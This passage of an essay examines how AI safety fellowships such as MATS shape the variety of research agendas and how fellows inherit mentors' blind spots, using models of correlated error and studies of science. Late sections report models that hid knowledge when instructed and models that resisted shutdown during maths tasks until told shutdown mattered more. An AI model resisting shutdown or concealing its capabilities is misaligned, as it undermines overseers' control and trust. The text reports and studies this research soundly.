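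Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, has studied how sharing results affects diversity. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* reviews his models alongside Kitcher's. In Zollman's best-known model, researchers choose between two methods, see their own results and those of their contacts, and use whichever method looks better. If everyone sees every result, a few unlucky experiments can persuade the whole community to drop the better method, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections take longer to agree but more often settle on the better method.

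Suppose, for example, that the better method fails its first trial 30% of the time. If one group runs the trial and everyone gives up on the method after a failure, the field loses it 30% of the time. If four groups each run their own trial before they hear from the others, all four fail less than 1% of the time, though this takes three more trials. Fellows who share an office and attend the same seminars are more like the well-connected community, which suggests that programmes in different cities could preserve some agendas that a single large one would lose.

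All of this assumes that people have some idea of how promising each agenda is. Kitcher admits that his exact probabilities are an idealisation, but thinks scientists can often sense when too many people are using one method. *Division of Cognitive Labor* assumes that scientists know less. It treats research approaches as points on a landscape whose heights scientists discover only by exploring. That is closer to AI safety, where nobody knows how well most agendas will work on future systems, so exploration is more valuable.

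### When concentration is better

A clear lead for one agenda doesn't by itself justify putting every researcher on it. In the example with 40 researchers, putting everyone on the first method would be the best plan only if it were at least about 55 times as promising as the second.

Time pressure is a stronger argument. If a deadline lets each researcher do only a tenth as much, k falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The chance of success is then 16% if all 40 use the first method and 15% if they split 23 to 17. With so little time, the first method never becomes crowded, so there is no reason to send anyone elsewhere. But concentrating gains only about one percentage point, much less than it loses when there is plenty of time.

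Concentration also helps when an agenda needs a critical mass, for example because researchers have to build shared tools first. Kitcher models this with an S-shaped curve, where progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. If each method needs all 40 people to reach its full potential, putting everyone on the first method gives a 50% chance of success, while an even split gives 40%.

When the choice is between two rival theories, Kitcher derives a condition for dividing the community:

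p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

The two theories have probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being true, which add up to 1, and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. Having everyone work on the true theory from the start is worth u₁, and having everyone work on the false one loses the same amount. Settling the question after dividing the work is worth u₂. With u₁ = 10, u₂ = 6 and p = 0.5, the community should divide unless the leading theory is more than 65% likely to be true. If delay halves u₂, the threshold falls to 57.5%.

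People who expect very powerful AI within a few years therefore have a reason to accept less variety in agendas than people who expect it in decades. But they still need to know which agenda is most promising. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed about which of two proposals was better barely more often than they would have by chance. The proposals were for single projects rather than whole agendas, but the result gives little reason to think anyone could pick the right agenda to concentrate on.

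### Places for neglected agendas

A programme that wants to support a wide range of agendas could reserve some places for neglected ones. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good distribution of researchers depends on institutions as well as an invisible hand. A fellowship is one such institution, and can change the distribution more easily than most because it chooses new mentors several times a year.

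MATS already does something similar when it accepts mentors with middling ratings for the sake of variety. In winter 2024–25, it also gave special weight to specialist advisers in certain neglected areas. This protects unusual work from people who don't understand it, but there may be very few specialists, and a single specialist may be mistaken about an agenda or too fond of it. Only one of the 12 advisers worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents.

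In the copying model, an agenda with only one of the 40 slots has a 36% chance of disappearing in the next cohort by chance alone, and reserving a place for it would remove that risk. If two of the 40 slots in every cohort went to agendas new to the programme, and the rest were filled by copying existing agendas at random, the effective number of agendas in the model would settle at about five instead of falling towards one.

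Reserving places for new agendas would also limit a favourite's share. Without reserved places, an agenda that grows 20% faster than the rest eventually takes every place. With two reserved per cohort, its share stops at about 70%. But this result depends on other people later copying the new agendas. If every reserved agenda ended with its first fellows, the favourite would hold 95% of the places. A programme that reserves places but can't help those fellows find funding or jobs afterwards would therefore achieve little and would harm their careers.

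Because advisers' ratings are so uncertain, a programme loses almost nothing by using variety to choose between two mentors with similar ratings. It loses much more if it replaces a mentor rated 9 with one rated 5. Some agendas are neglected because they have failed, so a programme should ask what evidence has come up since other researchers left them.

A small, temporary reserve of perhaps two to four of every 40 mentor places seems the best compromise. Each agenda could have at least two fellows, so that they can help each other, and keep its place for three cohorts. Specialists from outside the programme could then judge whether the results justify ordinary places. Before choosing the agendas, the programme would need to check what other fellowships offer, because an agenda that MATS neglects may be thriving elsewhere.

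Fellowships could make such decisions on better evidence if they jointly published the number of mentors and fellows on each agenda, using narrow categories that stay the same from year to year. The most useful addition would be the agendas of the mentors they turned down. If the agendas of mentors who applied stayed varied while those of accepted mentors became less so, selection would be narrowing the range. If both became less varied together, the cause would lie outside how fellowships select mentors, for example in what funders support or what the evidence has shown.

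## How fellows inherit their mentors' blind spots

A programme can offer many agendas and still have fellows who all make the same mistake. For example, researchers in control, evaluations and oversight might all assume that AI models will continue to reason in text that people can read. If developers switched to models that reason without words, work on all three agendas would suffer, even in a programme with a high effective number of agendas. Conversely, two interpretability researchers can disagree about whether anyone will ever fully understand a large model.

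An inherited blind spot is a mistaken or unexamined assumption that a trainee adopts from a mentor. It differs from agenda homogenization, which concerns what people work on. It is also harder to observe, because programmes can count the fellows on each agenda but people can't easily list assumptions they have never examined. Even when a mentor and a fellow clearly share such an assumption, the fellow may have held it before the fellowship, because people apply to streams whose assumptions they find plausible.

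### Trainees as "clones"

Mentors could spread an assumption without teaching it, by favouring trainees who already resemble them. *"Cloning" in Academe* (Blackburn, Chapman and Cameron, 1981), the survey that Ma and colleagues cite, found a pattern of this kind. Its list of 169 mentors came from 132 academics in English, psychology and sociology who had named their own mentors for an earlier study. Sixty-two of the mentors returned a usable questionnaire listing their most successful trainees.

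A "clone" in this study is a trainee who works at the same kind of institution as the mentor. Mentors at top-tier research universities named 102 trainees, of whom 45% worked in the top tier and 21% in the second. Mentors in the second tier named 36, of whom 22% worked in the top tier and 36% in the second. The survey did not cover what mentors or trainees believed about their subject.

Some of the mentors may have equated success with a prestigious job. Eleven mentors worked outside research universities, mainly in government and research laboratories. They named 33 trainees, of whom more than half worked at top-tier research universities and none worked in government.

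The study still suggests how a shared assumption could spread. Blackburn and colleagues think that mentors lose interest in trainees who take jobs at lower-ranked institutions. An AI safety mentor who sees agreement as a sign of good judgement might similarly write stronger references for fellows who agree with them. Those fellows would be more likely to get jobs and become mentors, so the assumption would become more common even if no mentor changed a fellow's mind.

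### What correlated errors cost

Researchers can correct one another's mistakes only if they don't all make the same ones. Suppose n researchers each estimate the chance that a safety technique will work on future models. Their errors all have the variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. The error in their average estimate then has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

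If their errors were independent, the average of m estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgments:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 100 researchers, the effective number is about 4.8 when ρ is 0.2 and about 17 when ρ is 0.05. Adding people hardly helps when ρ is high, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a ρ of 0.2, doubling the field to 200 researchers raises the effective number only to 4.9, while lowering ρ to 0.15 among the original 100 raises it to 6.3.

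The formula concerns errors, not opinions. Researchers who agree because they have all understood the evidence have highly correlated opinions, but this does no harm. Measuring ρ would require comparing many people's predictions with what happened.

The agreement Baig and colleagues measured gives a rough idea of ρ for single research proposals. If researchers' preferences follow a normal distribution, agreeing 53% of the time corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. The correlation of their errors could be lower, since they may sometimes have agreed because they were right. But these comparisons miss many blind spots, because an assumption that makes both proposals in a pair look better by the same amount doesn't affect which one a researcher prefers.

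A mild mistake that nearly everyone in the field makes could harm a programme more than ten different mistakes, each passed on by one mentor. In a programme with 100 fellows, split into ten streams of ten with one mentor each, suppose fellows' errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each stream and zero between streams. Averaging their judgments is then about as reliable as averaging 18 independent ones. If errors also have a correlation of 0.1 between streams, that number falls to 7, because there are ten times as many pairs of fellows in different streams as in the same one.

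### What happens after a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They then used an algorithm that groups papers by subject to define 3,076 narrow subfields around these scientists' recent work. Each subfield had an average of about 76 papers when the scientist died.

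For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues used 31,142 subfields around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. They looked at how publication changed after each death, relative to the comparison subfields over the same years:

| Papers in the subfield | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| By the scientist's former co-authors | −21% |
| By everyone else | +9% |
| By everyone else, in the least cited quarter of papers | −3% (not significant) |
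| By everyone else, in the most cited 1% of papers | +38% |
| By everyone else, citing the dead scientist | +8% |
| By everyone else, not citing the dead scientist | +16% |

Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though many were experienced researchers in other areas. They worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on newer ideas and on research from outside it. Within five years, their extra papers made up for those the co-authors no longer wrote.

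The eminent scientists had apparently discouraged outsiders from entering their fields, but few could have blocked them directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge NIH grant applications, and another three edited journals. Outsiders may have been reluctant to challenge a famous figure. Outsiders' output rose by 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited half of the scientists, compared with 4% for the other half.

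Former co-authors may also have kept outsiders away. Among the more highly cited scientists, outsiders' output rose by 14% when no co-author had recently sat on an NIH panel. When at least one had, it fell by an estimated 7.5%, though this is too imprecise to rule out a small rise. Azoulay and colleagues describe such comparisons as correlations, because subfields with well-placed co-authors may differ in other ways.

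The study is good evidence that prominent scientists affect who works in a subfield, but it did not measure beliefs, so it does not show that these scientists make false beliefs last longer. The newcomers' papers did not tend to overturn earlier work, and Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier research gives little support to the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. The co-authors' declining output does not show that they had changed their minds, since they had lost a partner who may have supplied ideas and money.

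Science as a whole did not clearly benefit either. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their papers in the new subfield replaced others they would have written elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping may help a subfield in its early days, when shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's work. AI safety might be young enough for this to apply, though the researchers warn against extending their results beyond the life sciences.

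The finding most relevant to fellowships is that experienced outsiders brought in ideas that insiders had not used. In 2026, MATS introduced a scoring system that gives applicants from distant fields less credit for their research skills. This may screen out some of the people most likely to question AI safety's assumptions.

### Research on scheming and the ape-language studies

Critics have accused AI safety researchers of a shared blind spot in their work on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. All 12 authors were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

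Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers took such moments as evidence of language without checking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace shared this belief and hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for apes in the wild. Terrace then recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted to see. Funders withdrew from the field after he published these results in 1979.

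Summerfield and colleagues take the risk of scheming seriously but find four faults in the research on it. Many claims rest on anecdotes, many studies lack hypotheses or control conditions, few specify what would count as scheming, and some describe models as "pretending" or "understanding" without enough evidence. In one study, for example, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge, and it did. The result shows that a model can hide what it knows, but the model may simply have been following instructions.

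Summerfield and colleagues suspect that groupthink contributes to these faults, because most of the papers come from a small, close-knit set of authors who expect very powerful AI soon. They do not measure how much the authors overlap or trace who trained whom. Their reference list does include several papers co-written by Evan Hubinger and several by Marius Hobbhahn, whom Hubinger mentored at MATS. But Hobbhahn worked on interpretability as a fellow, and concern about scheming may have drawn both men to the field before they met.

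The researchers knew about some of the faults, so those were not blind spots. One paper stated that its findings came from a single example and could not show how often the behaviour would occur. Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn heads, warned readers that a widely cited post was less rigorous than its published papers. People who leave out a control condition because they think a warning is urgent have made a deliberate trade-off. But a fellow who joins such a project might learn to leave out controls without learning when urgency justifies it.

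A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and largely accepted the points about anecdotes, controls and unclear theory. He argued that controls matter less when the aim is only to find one case where a model breaks its rules, just as one counterexample refutes a general claim. He rejected the objection to describing models in terms of beliefs and desires, which he considered the clearest and most accurate language. Such specific answers suggest that he had already noticed the faults, though the answers could still be wrong.

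Researchers in the field have also run some of the tests that the critics wanted. Summerfield and colleagues mention a report that models working on maths problems sometimes prevented their own shutdown, even when told to allow it. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Neel Nanda described how his colleague Sen Rajamanoharan investigated this at Google DeepMind. Rajamanoharan read the models' written reasoning, which described shutdown as something that would stop them from finishing the task. When he told them that allowing shutdown mattered more than the maths, they stopped preventing it.

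### Nanda's change of mind about interpretability

A mentor can discover a mistake after many fellows have learned it. Nanda told Wiblin that he no longer expected interpretability to explain models well enough to guarantee their safety, though he thought partial understanding would still be useful. In December 2025, he announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main goal and would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on concrete tasks.

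Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) explains part of the change. The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, neural networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature matches a concept people recognise. The team spent the first six months trying to make these features reproduce the model's activity more accurately. Nanda thinks he learned little from this, because it was unclear whether greater accuracy made the technique more useful.

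The team then tested the features on practical tasks. The features were useful for finding explanations that nobody had thought of. But they were worse at detecting a concept that researchers had already specified than simple methods such as linear probes, which look for a single pattern in the model's activity. Work based on the assumption that better scores meant progress had used a lot of resources. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, the autoencoders for one family of models took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as GPT-3, an early large language model.

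Fellows who trained with Nanda before the change may have picked up the same assumption. He told Wiblin that he takes on about eight MATS fellows every six months, so a mistake that lasted two years could reach more than 30 people. He also said that some researchers still do the kind of work that was popular three years earlier, such as interpreting models trained on small algorithmic tasks, and that he doesn't consider it very productive. This suggests that people can keep working on an idea after its supporters have lost confidence in it. But Nanda did not say whether any of these researchers were his former fellows, and they may have good reasons to disagree with him.

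Mentors' errors may spread to fellows more easily than their corrections. Fellows hear a mentor's assumptions every week, when they have little else to compare them with, and then base code, papers and job applications on them. If the mentor later changes their mind, former fellows may learn of it only from a post, when changing direction would be difficult. But a public correction can reach people the mentor never taught. Nanda published his reasons in writing, gave a talk and discussed his doubts at length in an interview, so his corrections may have spread further than the original assumption did through his fellows.

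A fellow who follows the correction may just be deferring to Nanda again, so following it wouldn't show that they had learned better judgement. Critics of the new approach argue that it steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind major discoveries. If the critics are right, fellows who copied Nanda both times will have moved from one mistaken approach to another.

Researchers could study this by measuring the share of interpretability papers that compare their method with a simple alternative, and checking whether it rose more after December 2025 among Nanda's former fellows than among other interpretability researchers. Reading the papers would also show whether the fellows had their own reasons for making the comparison or only repeated his.

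### MATS's measures against deference

MATS recognised early that fellows might defer too much. In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, Kidd (2023) responds to the worry that fellows would fail to examine their mentors' assumptions and so make the whole field's thinking worse. MATS told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor sees the problem without automatically accepting it. It also invited seminar speakers with opposing views and encouraged fellows to take ownership of their projects.

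One month into the in-person phase, each MATS fellow had to submit a research plan that described the danger the project addressed, how the work would reduce it, and what they would produce by when. Fellows usually shared an office with their own stream, but MATS tried to mix streams in housing and discussion groups. Several fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged from their mentors'.

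Kidd reports no test of whether any of these measures reduced deference. Fellows could change mentors, and several did, but these were probably people who already disagreed. A research plan makes assumptions visible, but a fellow can write an excellent one by repeating the mentor's argument. The plan would be more useful if someone from outside the stream read it and identified the assumption most likely to make the project worthless.

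Mixing streams could make the problem worse. In the example of ten streams, suppose mixing lowered the error correlation within streams from 0.5 to 0.3 but raised it between streams from 0.1 to 0.15. The effective number of judgments would fall from 7 to 6. Mixing could still be worthwhile if conversations with other streams made everyone's errors smaller, which the effective number doesn't measure.

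Fellows from different streams may also share many assumptions when they arrive. In 2023, MATS advertised mainly through AI safety and effective altruism channels, and required applicants to know the equivalent of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. People who have read the same material can debate often without questioning its assumptions.

Review by strangers can expose such assumptions, but AI safety researchers often go without it. Transformer reports that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons they gave for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues. One was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Summerfield and colleagues recommend adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree design a study together. A fellow and a sceptic could do this on a small scale by agreeing before an experiment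 which result would count against the mentor's view.

MATS could test mixed housing with little extra effort by randomly assigning some fellows to live with people from other streams. At the start and end of the programme, fellows and mentors would predict the results of experiments that other teams were about to finish. If errors became more alike within streams, but less so among fellows in mixed housing, the housing would be reducing the inheritance of blind spots. The predictions would also show whether mixed housing made fellows more accurate.

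### When a fellow should defer

Measures against deference can go too far, because a novice's own view may be worse than the mentor's. Suppose a mentor's estimates have an error variance of 1, a fellow's have a variance of 4, and their errors are independent. Copying the mentor would reduce the fellow's error variance from 4 to 1. The best weighted average, which gives the mentor's estimate four times as much weight as the fellow's, would reduce it only a little further, to 0.8. Complete deference is therefore nearly ideal for this fellow, and far better than ignoring the mentor.

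Other researchers would lose more if all fellows deferred. If ten such fellows copy the mentor, anyone who asks all 11 people still gets an estimate with a variance of 1. If the fellows instead write down their own estimates before they hear the mentor's, the best combination of all 11 has a variance of 0.29. Even if the fellows' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the variance is only 0.53. A fellow can therefore record an independent opinion first and then act mostly on the mentor's.

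Deference also saves time. A fellow who spent two days examining each of ten assumptions would use a third of the working days in a 12-week programme. It makes more sense to accept most of them for the length of the project and examine the one or two that would do the most damage if false.

A mentor's advice deserves the most trust on questions where the mentor has often later learned the right answer, such as whether a bug caused a surprising graph. It deserves less trust on how AI systems will work in five years, because nobody has had much feedback on such predictions. Fellows may find these predictions harder to question than debugging advice, since they are often the reason the mentor's stream exists.

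Even when the more senior person is right, a test can be worth running. Nanda thought the models that resisted shutdown might be showing a real danger and wanted to investigate them, while his manager thought the result was uninteresting. The manager turned out to be right, but the team had to run the test to learn why the models had resisted.
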